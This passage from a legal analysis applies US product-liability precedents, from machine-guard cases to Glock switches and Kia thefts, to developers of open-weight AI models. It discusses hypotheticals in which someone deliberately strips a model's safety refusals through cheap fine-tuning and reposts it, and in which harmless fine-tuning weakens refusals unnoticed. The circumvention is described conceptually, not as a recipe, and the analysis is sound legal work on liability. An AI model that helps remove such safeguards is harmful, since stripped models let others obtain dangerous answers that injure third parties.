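In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), another dispute about Navy equipment, the U.S. Supreme Court took a middle course. The manufacturers had delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later because the equipment needed it to work as intended. The justices held, six to three, that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when its product requires a part, it knows or has reason to know that the part is likely to make the combined product dangerous, and it has no reason to think users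 will realize the danger. They rejected a broader duty based only on foreseeability because manufacturers would have to imagine and warn about every possible combination.

A finished chat model does not require fine-tuning, so D would probably owe no warning under this test. The argument for a duty to warn is stronger for a raw pretrained model, since the Court included products that would be useless without the added part. Even then, the test would help B's pupil more than P, because B might not realize the danger and A certainly did. The decision concerns warnings, not design, and it applies to injuries under maritime law, so state courts are free to choose another rule.

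### How much help is substantial participation

If D's model is sound in itself, a claimant has to show that D substantially participated in the modifier's design. Comment e, which the Tennessee court adopted, gives examples of such participation. The maker of the finished product may ask the supplier to design a component specifically for that product, or to help change the product so that the component fits. The supplier may also play a large part in choosing the component. Building a component to the buyer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical service or advice "by itself".

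**Publishing a fine-tuning guide** would probably not count as participating in the integration. Ford gave the companies that finished its trucks manuals on where they could drill or weld the frame, and it ran a free telephone line for technical questions. The appeals court in *Boyle* still concluded that Ford had not participated in the integration at all. D's guide would be just as general, and D would not know who was reading it.

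D would take on more risk if it recommended a specific recipe for children's tutors in its guide. In a 1973 case that the Tennessee court discussed, a lumber supplier escaped strict liability after bleachers collapsed, partly because it had not recommended the inferior grade of wood that the builder used. D could not make that argument if it recommended training examples that it knew would weaken the model's refusals.

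D can warn modifiers about the weakness without taking on responsibility for their products. In *Pantazis*, a man died when a spinning joint under his dump truck caught his clothing. Mack Trucks had sold the incomplete truck, and another company had made a device that drew power from its engine. His widow argued that because both companies had warned about moving parts, they had assumed a duty to warn fully. The Massachusetts Appeals Court rejected the argument. But the widow did not claim that either component had a design defect, so the decision would not protect D from a claim that the model itself was badly designed.

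**Hosting the fine-tuning** is a closer question. Suppose B uploads its lesson transcripts and D's computers do the retraining. If B chooses the data and settings and D treats every customer alike, D can describe the hosting as a technical service within comment e. That description is less plausible if D decides how to train the tutor or adds its own examples.

Whatever a court decides about participation, hosting creates another problem for D, because D now gives B the retrained file, which already has the weaker refusals. The pupil could argue that this file is the component D supplied and that it was defective when it left D's control. D would also have had a chance to test it.

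**Advising B directly** could easily count as substantial participation, depending on how far the advice went. Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, discusses a Rhode Island case, *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting*. A contractor gave Colmar the length, width, speed and motor type for a conveyor, and Colmar worked out which parts it needed and supplied them. An unguarded pulley later caught a worker's arm. The court let a jury consider Colmar's liability but dismissed the claim against the pulley's manufacturer, which had taken no part in the design.

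D would be in Colmar's position if its engineers chose a model for B's pupils, selected the training examples and reviewed the tutor before its launch. Answering B's question about an error message would be ordinary technical advice. The pupil would still have to prove that the integration made the tutor defective and that the defect caused the burns. D's work with B would not help P, because it is unrelated to what A made.

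Fischer doubts that Colmar should have faced a jury. Colmar said the contractor had to make the guard at the site, so Colmar may have been unable to provide it no matter how much it had helped with the design. D would have a harder time making this objection, because an engineer choosing B's training examples could have included refusals. The rule gives developers a reason to stay out of their customers' projects, even when their help would make the results safer. Comment e reduces the problem by protecting routine advice, but a cautious lawyer might still tell D not to review B's tutor.

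### Whether the model is sound in itself

Fischer expects substantial participation to be rare, so most disputes will depend on whether the component itself is defective. For components with many uses, Mansfield proposes making the supplier responsible for dangers that accompany most or all of those uses, and the maker of the finished product responsible for dangers that arise only in particular ones. Two illustrations in the *Restatement* show the difference. The maker of a swimming-pool liner without depth markings is liable if the missing markings make the liner defective for every pool. A supplier of bulk foam with many uses is not liable for failing to warn about the risk of making disposable dishes from it, even if the supplier knows of that risk.

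P and the pupil would compare the model to the liner, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. D would compare it to foam, because an invoice sorter with weak refusals is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the danger appears only when someone puts the model in front of a child or a criminal. Both descriptions are accurate, since the loss of refusals is common to many uses but the resulting injuries are not. Mansfield's test does not settle whether the danger is the loss of refusals or the injuries. The claimants' comparison seems better for a chat model, since its main use is answering strangers' questions, and D's seems better for a raw pretrained model.

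Responsibility can also be divided between the maker of a part and the company that builds the product. Fischer describes an air valve that could make a machine move after someone had switched it off. Pressure left in the air lines closed a box-stacking machine's plates on a man trying to clear a jam. The valve's maker was in the best position to know about the hazard, and there was evidence that one set of instructions would have suited every buyer. The court let a jury decide whether the maker should have provided them. On Fischer's analysis, the valve maker should find the danger and pass on what it learns, and the company that builds the machine should act on it. Similarly, D could tell B how much fine-tuning weakens the refusals, and B could retest its tutor. This approach makes sense in the pupil's case but does not help P, because A would ignore the information or exploit it.

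To decide who should have provided a safety device, Fischer favors three factors from *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1978 federal appeal about a garbage truck without a backup alarm: trade custom, the companies' relative expertise, and the stage at which installing the device is most practical. Developers customarily train chat models to refuse. D knows far more than B about how its training works, though B knows more about children and lessons. The most practical stage depends on the safeguard. B should add a filter for a school subject, but durable refusals have to come from D.

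Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem* proposes a simpler division for AI. The developer of the base model would be responsible for "structural defects", which arise in pretraining and which later modifiers cannot repair. Whoever fine-tunes or deploys the model would be responsible for "instructional defects", including training a model to produce harmful content. Under this division, A alone would be responsible for A's conduct. But the post holds base developers responsible mainly because nobody downstream can fix the problem, and that reason also applies to refusals that are too easy to remove, at least when the person downstream wants them removed. The proposal is not law, and it does not classify this weakness as structural or instructional.

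The component-parts rule therefore gives D a good defense to a claim that rests only on the dangers of B's tutor, but no defense to a claim that D's model was already defective when D released it. To decide the second claim, a court has to compare the model with the safer versions that D could have published.

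## When a later modification relieves the original maker

Even if D's model had a design defect at release, D can raise the substantial-modification defense, arguing that the file that led to the injury was no longer the one it published. This defense fits A's copy better than the component-parts rule does, because A built nothing with the model and only removed its refusals. Courts developed it mainly in lawsuits over machines whose owners had taken off, cut through or switched off a guard. They disagree about whether a maker can still use the defense if it could foresee the change, as D could.

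### Two rules about altered products

The older rule is in Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which many states took as the starting point for strict liability. The seller of a defective product is liable if the product "is expected to and does reach the user or consumer without substantial change" (quoted in a concurring opinion in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Brown v. United States Stove Co*, 1984). Under the official comments, a seller who delivers a safe product is not responsible when later mishandling makes it harmful. There may be an exception when the seller expects buyers to process or change the product, as D arguably did, since it published the weights partly so that people could retrain them.

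Whether a later change relieves the seller depends heavily on the word "expected". One federal appeals court read the wording to mean that only unexpected changes do, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted that passage with approval in *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984). New York's courts have been much more favorable to manufacturers.

The *Restatement (Third)* covers modification in comment p to Section 2. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, a trade publication, the newer approach requires manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification when they design a product and write its warnings. Under this approach, a foreseeable modification is part of the evidence on whether the original design was defective and whether the defect caused the injury, but it does not end the case by itself.

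### A hole in the safety gate

The best-known version of the stricter rule comes from *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. In 1965 Plastic Jewel Parts bought a Reed-Prentice molding machine to make beads on a continuous nylon cord. The machine had a safety gate with a Plexiglas window and would not run while the gate was open. The beaded cord could not pass through the closed gate, so Plastic Jewel cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks, somehow got his hand through the hole, and the molds closed on it. A jury assigned Reed-Prentice 40 percent of the liability, but the Court of Appeals dismissed the case.

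Reed-Prentice knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen two machines with the same alteration at the plant, and it had written to complain that Plastic Jewel had "completely flaunted the safeties". The dissenting judge added that this was the fourth such machine Plastic Jewel had bought, and that Plastic Jewel could not make the beads without the hole. According to expert testimony, two-handed controls costing $200 would have made the $28,000 machine safe for the job.

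The majority nevertheless held that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been", and that manufacturers do not have to design safety features that users cannot circumvent. The court applied this to negligence as well as strict liability. It also recognized that workers' compensation law often stops an injured employee from suing the employer, but said this was no reason to make the manufacturer pay instead.

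D could use almost all of this against P. Like Plastic Jewel, A deliberately bypassed a safety feature. D also knew less than Reed-Prentice did, because it could predict that somebody would remove the model's refusals but not who. P's complaint that A is anonymous or has no money is no stronger than Robinson's complaint that he could not sue his employer.

*Robinson* is still good law in New York. The New York Appellate Digest's *Strict Products Liability Cause of Action Against Forklift Manufacturer Properly Dismissed* (2015) describes a claim that failed because the forklift's owner had disabled a switch meant to stop the machine when the driver left the seat. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024) reports a similar outcome for a butcher's apprentice who lost an arm after coworkers removed a guard to speed up their work. The concurring judge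 in *Brown* listed comparable results under the laws of other states, including Utah, Illinois and Ohio.

### Guards designed to come off

Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals recognized an exception. The manufacturer had sold a forklift with an overhead guard that was attached but removable. Somebody removed the guard, and a roll of paper fell on Pablo Lopez's head while he was unloading a pallet with the forklift. The court let the case continue, without deciding that the forklift was defective, because there was evidence that it was "purposefully manufactured to permit its use without the safety guard".

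A year earlier in the same case, the New York Appellate Division had explained in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985) why *Robinson* was different. The hole in *Robinson* permanently destroyed the gate's usefulness, and nobody could think the hole was meant to make the machine more versatile or easier to clean.

Later courts have kept the exception narrow. In *Darsan v. Guncalito Corp* (1989), an employee had removed the guard from a meat grinder to reach the mechanism more easily. The New York Appellate Division dismissed the design claim because three heavy rivets had held the guard on and the employer's president described it as "sealed in". The Appellate Division also refused to apply the exception to a starter switch in *Mackney v. Ford Motor Co* (1998), because Ford had not designed the switch to be removable or bypassable. In Texas, even a removable guard did not make a loader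 defective in *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995).

Suppose that D's license lets anyone fine-tune the model and that D publishes the training software to do it. P would argue that this case is like *Lopez*. Plastic Jewel altered its machine over the manufacturer's objection, whereas D invited the public to alter the model and supplied the tools. The software used to train the model on contracts will also remove its refusals if someone gives it different examples, and a little retraining is enough. Without its refusals, the model remains useful for everything else, as a forklift does without its overhead guard. The Appellate Division thought versatility might explain a removable guard, and versatility is one of the main reasons to publish weights.

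D would answer that permission to change a product is not permission to disable its safety features. The forklift's manufacturer made the guard detachable, whereas D made the model changeable but provided no setting for turning off its refusals. The refusals are easy to remove because nobody has found a dependable way to make them permanent, not because D intended it. The switch in *Mackney* could be bypassed, and someone had done so, but the court asked whether Ford had designed it to be bypassed.

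D has the better argument if P can show only a general license and general-purpose tools. *Lopez* depends on what the manufacturer intended for the safety feature, and ease of removal is only indirect evidence of that. The answer would change if D published a recipe for removing refusals or advertised that users could remove them. Even if D had a respectable reason for doing so, such as helping researchers or companies that need a model to classify abusive messages, it would still have made the model for use without the safeguard, and P would have a good case for getting to a jury.

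D might then turn to New York's rule on optional safety equipment, which can excuse a manufacturer when the buyer chose to do without a safety device. The Federalist Society's *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses* (2009) quotes the rule's three conditions. The buyer must know the product thoroughly and know that the device is available, the product must be reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer must be in a position to weigh the risks of its own use. A company that sorts invoices with D's model could meet all three. B could not, because it did not know it was giving up any protection. A knew what it was doing, but by reposting the model it made the choice for thousands of strangers whose uses it could not assess.

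### Guards that break in ordinary use

The pupil has a much better precedent in the New York Court of Appeals' *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). Peter Smith, a grape farmer, owned a tractor-driven post-hole digger. A plastic shield covered the joint where a rotating shaft entered the gearbox. When Smith dug deep holes, the shield hit the ground, and after a few years it was too battered to stay on. He threw it away and did not replace it, although a new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit. He then lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, caught her jacket on the exposed joint and lost her arm.

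The companies that made and sold the digger relied on *Robinson*, since Smith had removed the shield and everyone agreed that an intact one would have prevented the accident. The court ruled against them. The modification defense requires that the product was safe when sold, so a claimant can defeat it by showing that the safety feature was itself defective. Smith said the shield had already stopped protecting anyone when he removed it, so he was not disabling a working safety feature for convenience. The companies' engineers had never tested how well the shield survived contact with the ground, though one admitted that such contact sometimes happened during field trials.

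The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million. The jury had assigned 67 percent of the liability to the manufacturer, distributor and dealer and 30 percent to Smith. It had also heard that a protruding nut and bolt made the joint dangerous, so the verdict may not have depended on the shield.

B's lesson transcripts affected the refusals much as the soil affected Smith's shield. B was using the model as D intended, and the safeguard failed as a side effect. B is less to blame than Smith in one respect, because Smith knew the shield was gone and B did not know the refusals had weakened. The pupil's lawyers would ask whether D fine-tuned its own model on harmless data before release and measured the effect on its refusals. By June 2026 the problem had been in the research literature for years, so a developer that skipped this test would look a lot like the engineers in *Hoover*.

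D could argue that ordinary digging left the rest of Smith's machine unchanged, while fine-tuning rewrites the model. But D expected and encouraged that rewriting, so it would be odd to treat it as an outsider's act. D could also argue that B should have retested its tutor. But the court in *Hoover* accepted only that owners have to maintain their machines, not that they have to keep replacing defective safety parts. The court's most helpful remark for D is that it was not necessarily endorsing the view that every safety device must last as long as the product. A safeguard that survives most harmless fine-tuning, and weakens only after a great deal of it, might therefore be good enough.

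P would also like to use *Hoover*, by arguing that refusals anyone can strip in ten minutes were defective from the start, whatever A did later. But the court expressly kept *Robinson* for cases where someone sets out to defeat a safety feature. The dissenting judge thought the two decisions incompatible. In his view, a claimant always has to show negligent design, so a defense available only to careful manufacturers would be "meaningless". His objection has some force, but the majority's distinction between a guard that fails and a guard that someone defeats is workable, and B falls in the first category and A in the second. In New York, then, the pupil's design claim would probably reach a jury and P's probably would not.

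### Warning about a missing guard

A claimant who loses the design claim in New York may still have a claim for failure to warn. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant, lost his hand in a supermarket's meat grinder in 1993. His employer had removed the guard, and the machine had no warning that it should have one. In 1998 the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when the modification defense bars the design claim. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which had asked for that ruling, then upheld Liriano's verdict in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*. The judges reasoned that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous, but a new worker may not know that guards exist and that he can ask for one, and he could learn this from a warning.

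Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, called this an unfortunate expansion of the law. Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, but one of their objections is hard to dismiss. The court presumed that a label would have helped Liriano, even though he could not read English. The first jury seems to have thought the manufacturer's part was small, since it assigned Hobart 5 percent of the fault and the employer 95 percent. A second jury later put a third of the fault on Liriano.

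Later cases reached different results. A 2005 New York decision allowed a warning claim despite a substantial modification. The New York Appellate Division's *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999) distinguished *Liriano*, stressing that Hobart knew users were routinely removing its guards. D has that kind of knowledge. In the 2024 grinder case, however, the warning claim failed because the apprentice should have understood the danger without a label.

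Like Liriano, the pupil didn't know that a safeguard was missing. D can't put a label on B's tutor, but if D had warned B, B might have retested the model. This theory doesn't help P, because neither A nor the stranger wanted the refusals.

### Foreseeable alteration in New Jersey

Manuel Soler worked on a die-casting machine that came without a safety gate and required its operator to press a button to start each cycle. His employer added a gate and a trip wire that made the machine run continuously. When Soler reached in to free a stuck casting, the machine started again and closed on his hand. The trial judge dismissed the case because the employer had turned the machine into something entirely different. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in *Soler*, holding that a manufacturer remains liable if the original defect, here the lack of a gate that cut the power, contributed to the accident.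 The manufacturer can also be liable for a danger that the alteration created, if the alteration was foreseeable and the manufacturer could have prevented it or reduced the harm.

*Brown*, decided the same day, is even closer to the dispute over D's model, because the alleged defect was that a safety device was too easy to remove. Fred Brown's employer had removed the automatic shut-off from a gas heater about fifteen years before the accident and was running the heater at roughly 100 times the intended pressure. The gas flared up and set Brown's clothes on fire. His expert said the trade knew that people abused such heaters, and that left-handed screw threads, which would have cost "a few pennies" more, would have made the shut-off much harder to remove. The manufacturer replied that standard threads let any repairer service the heater cheaply.

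The court rejected *Robinson* by name and held that a jury could have found the design defective. Brown still lost because he had evidence only that different threads would have made removal "more difficult", not that they would have prevented it or made it unlikely. The people involved had misused a heater for fifteen years and seemed hard to discourage.

Both decisions still guide trials. The New Jersey Courts publish a model jury instruction that cites them and under which jurors decide whether the alteration was reasonably foreseeable when the product left the defendant's control. Their instruction on causation also cites both decisions, alongside a case from 2022.

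P would have little trouble with foreseeability in New Jersey. The test is what the industry's general experience would lead a manufacturer to expect, and by 2026 people had downloaded models stripped of their safeguards millions of times. Causation is the main obstacle, because P has to show that a more durable safeguard would probably have stopped A even though A was trying to remove it. In one way, the facts are worse for P than they were for Brown. Harder threads would have obstructed every owner who wanted to alter a heater, but once one person strips a model, everyone else can download the result. D could also use the stranger's crime to contest causation.

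B was not trying to remove the model's refusals, so the pupil needs to prove only that a better design would probably have kept them through ordinary fine-tuning.

### What a ban on removing safeguards would change

D could keep its permission to fine-tune but forbid modifiers to remove the refusals. In New York the ban would help D answer *Lopez*, because it is evidence that D did not make the model to be used without the refusals. The closest equivalent in the machine cases is Reed-Prentice's angry letter, which did the company no harm. But *Robinson* would probably defeat P's design claim even without the ban, so the ban matters most if D has also published something that looks like an invitation to remove the refusals.

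In New Jersey the same clause might not help D. Foreseeability depends on what people can be expected to do, and the contract will not deter A, who is anonymous and against whom D has no practical way to enforce it. P's lawyers could even present the ban as proof that D had the danger in mind, as the dissenting judge in *Robinson* did with the letter. The ban would not waive P's claim either, because P never agreed to the license.

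A ban in the license would not protect D from the pupil's claim. Smith's digger carried decals telling users to keep all shields in place, but the design claim still succeeded. If D worded the clause broadly enough to cover accidental weakening, B would have breached it by doing the fine-tuning that the rest of the license allowed.

D would get more protection by telling modifiers that refusals wear down, giving them a test that measures the loss, and requiring them to run it before they release anything. The court in *Hoover* said the case might have been different if the companies had proved the shield was reasonably designed but expected to wear out and need replacing. Requiring the test would help D make that argument about B, provided the refusals were reasonably durable to begin with.

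## Products blamed for being easy to convert or misuse

In most of the machine cases, an employer disabled a guard to get work done. P's lawsuit instead involves a deliberate wrong by A, followed by a crime by the stranger. It is closer to the cases about products that criminals or drug users could easily put to harmful use: Glock pistols, Kia and Hyundai cars, and the painkiller OxyContin.

### Glock pistols and the switch

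A semiautomatic pistol fires once for each pull of the trigger, but a "Glock switch" makes it keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger down. According to ProPublica, the device is about the size of a thimble, and people can make one on a 3D printer for a few dollars.

The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Platkin v. Glock, Inc* (2025) summarizes the state's complaint that anyone can, in minutes, fit a Glock pistol with a switch that makes it fully automatic, firing up to 1,200 rounds a minute. The alleged flaw is that the trigger bar, which the switch manipulates, can be reached from outside the gun. New Jersey says a safer design would close off that access, that officials repeatedly asked Glock for such a change, and that Glock had shown in Europe that it could make one. Glock replies that its pistols are safe as sold and that criminals create the danger afterward.

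Glock has so far failed to get these lawsuits dismissed. A judge let Chicago's case continue in September 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol ‘Switches’*, 2025), and Glock could not get an early appeal (Beecher Local, *Glock can’t appeal judge’s greenlighting of Chicago’s ‘switches’ suit*, 2026). Minnesota's claims survived in August 2025 and New Jersey's in October 2025. Minnesota's case was still pending in November 2026, when detectives in the state announced that they had seized nearly 1,000 switches (O'Neal, *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*, 2026). Everytown Law, which represents plaintiffs, counts a ruling in favor of Maryland and Baltimore as the fifth refusal to dismiss such a case. Delaware sued in October 2026. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so these rulings don't settle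 whether the pistol is defective.

Some legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. California's Assembly Bill 1127, which became law in October 2025, bars licensed dealers from selling pistols from July 2026 if they have a cross-shaped trigger bar and someone can convert them by hand or with household tools. Also in October 2025, Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its models and introduce a "V Series". Observers linked the redesign to the lawsuits and the new law, though Glock said it was simplifying its range. Under the federal rules of evidence, a claimant generally can't use a later redesign to prove that the earlier product was defective, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the manufacturer denies that. The same rule would apply if D later released a model with stronger safeguards.

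Similar laws in other states have been challenged in court. Connecticut banned the sale of new handguns that can be "readily converted" to automatic fire, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban in October 2026 (Dwyer, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*, 2026). Glock had argued that the law should not cover its guns and was unconstitutionally vague if it did. Glock also said that officials would not say clearly whether certain pistols were illegal (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*). It sued over Maryland's ban in November (Knighton, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*, 2026). A rule against models that people can "readily" retrain would invite the same complaint of vagueness. California's reference to household tools is more precise, but fine-tuning, whose cost depends on the model's size and the modifier's skill, has no obvious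 equivalent.

### Why gun cases are an awkward precedent

The *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005) gives the gun industry a protection that AI developers don't have. It bars "qualified civil liability actions", broadly meaning lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over other people's criminal misuse of guns. The exception for design defects is narrow because, if a deliberate criminal act caused the gun to fire, the Act treats that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. Congress has therefore largely settled whether a criminal's choice relieves a gun manufacturer of liability, but the same question is still open for developers of AI models.

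The governments suing Glock rely mainly on another exception, for companies that knowingly violate a statute on the sale or marketing of guns. Chicago uses a 2023 amendment to Illinois's consumer-fraud law. New Jersey uses a public-nuisance statute that, in Glock's description, treats a company's conduct as a proximate cause even when a criminal intervenes. That rule favors plaintiffs on causation, where another legislature had favored the industry. A U.S. Senate (2026) discussion draft from June would narrow the exception by excluding claims based on nuisance or negligence.

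The New Jersey ruling helps P most on ordinary product liability. The judge held that the attorney general had stated a claim under the state's product liability statute by alleging that conversion was foreseeable and that Glock refused to redesign the pistol despite viable alternatives. That agrees with earlier New Jersey decisions on foreseeable alteration. But the claim was part of a public-nuisance action, so the ruling doesn't show that an injured person could win damages.

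P could compare A to someone who fits a switch, since both use a cheap, well-known method to remove a limit the manufacturer built in. The comparison is weaker for lawful modification. Glock itself points out that federal law treats an unattached switch as a machine gun, so a design that blocks switches restricts lawful owners very little. But a safeguard that blocked all retraining would stop B's lawful and useful fine-tuning along with A's.

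The harm from A's conduct is harder to contain because anyone can copy A's altered file for almost nothing, whereas each switch converts one pistol and the police can seize it.

### Cars without immobilizers

An engine immobilizer stops a car from starting without the right key. The Sixth Circuit's *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al* (2025), a federal appeals decision under Ohio law, describes the allegations against Kia and Hyundai. An immobilizer cost about $170 per car, and by 2015, 96 percent of other companies' cars had one, compared with 26 percent of Kias and Hyundais. The ignition assembly on the affected cars also broke apart easily, so a thief with a USB cord or pliers could drive off in under 90 seconds. Thefts in Milwaukee rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2021, and instructional videos later spread the method among teenagers as the "Kia Challenge".

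In 2023, a 15-year-old fleeing the police in a stolen Kia hit and killed Matthew Moshi. The same year, a 16-year-old in a stolen Hyundai seriously injured Donald Strench. Moshi's estate and Strench claimed that the cars' lack of immobilizers was a design defect. The trial court dismissed both cases because of what the thieves had done.

### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

A claimant must prove that the defect was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause connected to it closely enough for the law to impose responsibility. A later act by another person can break that connection, and an act that does is called a superseding cause. Deliberate crimes are the most likely to do so.

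Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* limits the defense. A third party's act, even a crime, does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. For example, a locksmith who carelessly installs a faulty lock can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary made the work careless.

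Ohio has a special line of cases about drivers who leave their keys in the car. In 1964, its Supreme Court held that such a driver was not liable when a thief stole the car and injured someone. The court reaffirmed the rule in 1985, despite government statistics showing that stolen cars are often involved in accidents, because it did not want to make every car owner an insurer against thieves.

The Sixth Circuit decided, two to one, that this rule does not protect manufacturers from product liability claims. Ohio law judges foreseeability from the defendant's position and expects a manufacturer to be an expert on its own product. The carmakers also had to comply with a federal anti-theft standard that regulators had adopted partly to reduce crashes. When regulators introduced the standard in 1968, they cited evidence that 18.2 percent of stolen cars were later involved in accidents. The court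 therefore let the design and warning claims continue.

The dissenting judge thought the majority had confused defect with causation. Foreseeable theft might make the design defective, but the claimant must separately prove that the defect proximately caused the injury. He also asked how a thief could break the chain of causation for the owner who left the key but not for the manufacturer, who was further from the accident. He questioned whether manufacturers liable for thieves' crashes would also have to compensate banks robbed with stolen cars.

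These are good questions, and even under Section 449 the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant was at fault. But the majority has a reasonable answer on crashes, because preventing them was one of the safety standard's purposes. It would be much harder to argue that the standard was also meant to prevent bank robberies.

P has a stronger argument than Moshi's estate in one respect. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests so that people won't use the answers to hurt others, and the stranger used such answers to hurt P. If a court found D's design defective because people could easily strip the refusals and misuse the model, it would be odd to treat that same misuse as a superseding cause. Timing also helps P. The Sixth Circuit gave the Kia Challenge no weight because it began years after the companies had built the cars, whereas people were commonly removing refusals from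 models before D released its own.

D's best answer is that the chain of events is longer than in *Moshi*, where the person who stole the car also crashed it. P's injury required A to alter and repost the model, and then a second person to obtain a dangerous answer and act on it. Ohio requires "directness" as well as foreseeability, and directness depends partly on the number of steps between the defendant's conduct and the injury. The Sixth Circuit did not decide the directness issue because the appeals concerned only foreseeability.

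The pupil has less to worry about, because B committed no crime and D should have expected its carelessness.

### Whether manufacturers owe a duty to prevent theft

Cities have also sued the carmakers for their losses from the thefts. In June 2025, the Ninth Circuit let the cities' negligence claims continue under Ohio and Wisconsin law in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025). The carmakers argued that they had no duty to protect cities from criminals with whom they had no special relationship. The court answered that the claims concerned the companies' own duty to design and distribute cars with reasonable care. P could use that reasoning against D, although the decision is not binding precedent.

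One judge dissented because the federal anti-theft standard was meant to let manufacturers choose how to prevent theft. In her view, state negligence law therefore could not require an immobilizer. D could make a similar argument only if federal law set a binding standard for model safeguards and left the method to developers.

The same court asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the carmakers owed New York cities a duty of care, and the Court of Appeals agreed to consider the question in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). The U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby, urged it to hold that foreseeability alone creates no duty to prevent crime. The case settled in April 2026 before the Court of Appeals answered, so P would still have to argue the point in New York.

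In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit revived other claims, brought by about 200 insurers against the carmakers' Korean parent companies, as Santiago reports in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (2026). The ruling concerned whether a California court could hear the claims. The judges noted that the companies had made immobilizers standard on the same models in Canada, which would help a claimant show that the safer design was practical.

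### Repairs after sale

In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia settled with 36 attorneys general. Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Reach Settlement With State AGs Over Car Theft Wave* (2025) reports that future cars must have immobilizers or equivalent technology. Owners of existing cars can get a zinc sleeve that protects the ignition cylinder, and according to Fortune (2025), dealers were expected to offer the repair until early 2027. The cost could exceed $500 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). An earlier software fix had been less successful. Carrier Management (2025) describes a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after that fix.

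D could not run a repair program like this. D can publish a stronger version of its model, but it doesn't know who has copies of the old one, and A has no reason to replace a stripped model with one that refuses.

The immobilizer is also much easier to prove as an alternative design than anything P can offer. Kia and Hyundai left out a cheap device that most competitors used and that did not interfere with lawful driving. By contrast, refusals can be removed from open-weight models generally, and any safeguard P proposes would have to let people like B keep adapting the model.

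### Crush-resistant painkillers

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid that the tablet releases over many hours. People who wanted the whole dose at once could crush the tablets and snort or inject the drug. In 2010, the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original tablets with ones that were harder to crush and turned into a thick gel when wet.

The main wave of opioid litigation concerned marketing and distribution, so it offers limited guidance on whether a crushable tablet is a design defect. The regulation of these drugs is more useful because it shows what evidence might support a claim that a product resists misuse. Under the FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, manufacturers should consider four kinds of study:

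- **Laboratory studies** test how easily people can crush or dissolve the product and extract the drug.
- **Pharmacokinetic studies** measure how quickly the drug enters the blood, and at what concentration, when people take the product intact or after tampering with it.
- **Clinical abuse-potential studies** usually give the product to experienced recreational users and ask how much they like the effects and whether they would take it again.
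- **Postmarket studies** examine whether abuse and its consequences have fallen among the public since the product went on sale.

The first three can take place before a drug goes on the market and can support a claim that the product should make abuse more difficult or less attractive, but not that it has reduced abuse in practice. Citeline's *Abuse Reduction Claim In Opioid Label Will Be Difficult To Attain* noted, when the guidance was a draft, that FDA saw no clear epidemiological method for proving such a reduction. The guidance, which FDA still lists as final, is not binding. FDA doesn't expect deterrence to be perfect, since any opioid tablet must deliver its drug to the patient.

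A developer could likewise test how much work it takes to remove a model's refusals and what the altered model can do. Those results would not prove that fewer people were harmed after release. The postmarket stage would be especially difficult for D, which has no record of how people use its model. Still, a court should not demand proof of a population-wide reduction in harm before accepting that an alternative design is safer. P has to show that the alternative would probably have prevented one injury, not that it would have reduced misuse overall.

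### From OxyContin to heroin

In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert, Powell and Pacula examined the effects of the new tablets by comparing US states according to how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. If the new tablets drove people to other drugs, the effect should be largest where misuse had been most common. OxyContin misuse fell more in those states, but heroin deaths rose faster there, and the researchers found little evidence of a matching fall in overall overdose deaths. They concluded that many users had switched to heroin.

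The study compares states rather than following individual users, so it can't show who switched. Another change that affected the same states at the same time could explain part of the result, but the timing and the difference between states make substitution a convincing explanation. The new tablets may still have protected people who had not yet started misusing opioids. However, the finding means that testing the tablet alone could not measure the effect on public health, just as testing one AI model may reveal little about total harm if people can switch to another.

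FDA feared that people would seek out generic opioids that were easier to abuse than the originals. According to RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals, a generic version of an abuse-deterrent opioid must therefore be "no less abuse deterrent" than the original by every potential route of abuse. A regulator can apply one standard to many competing products, although FDA could not apply this one to heroin. P's lawsuit, by contrast, would directly bind only D.

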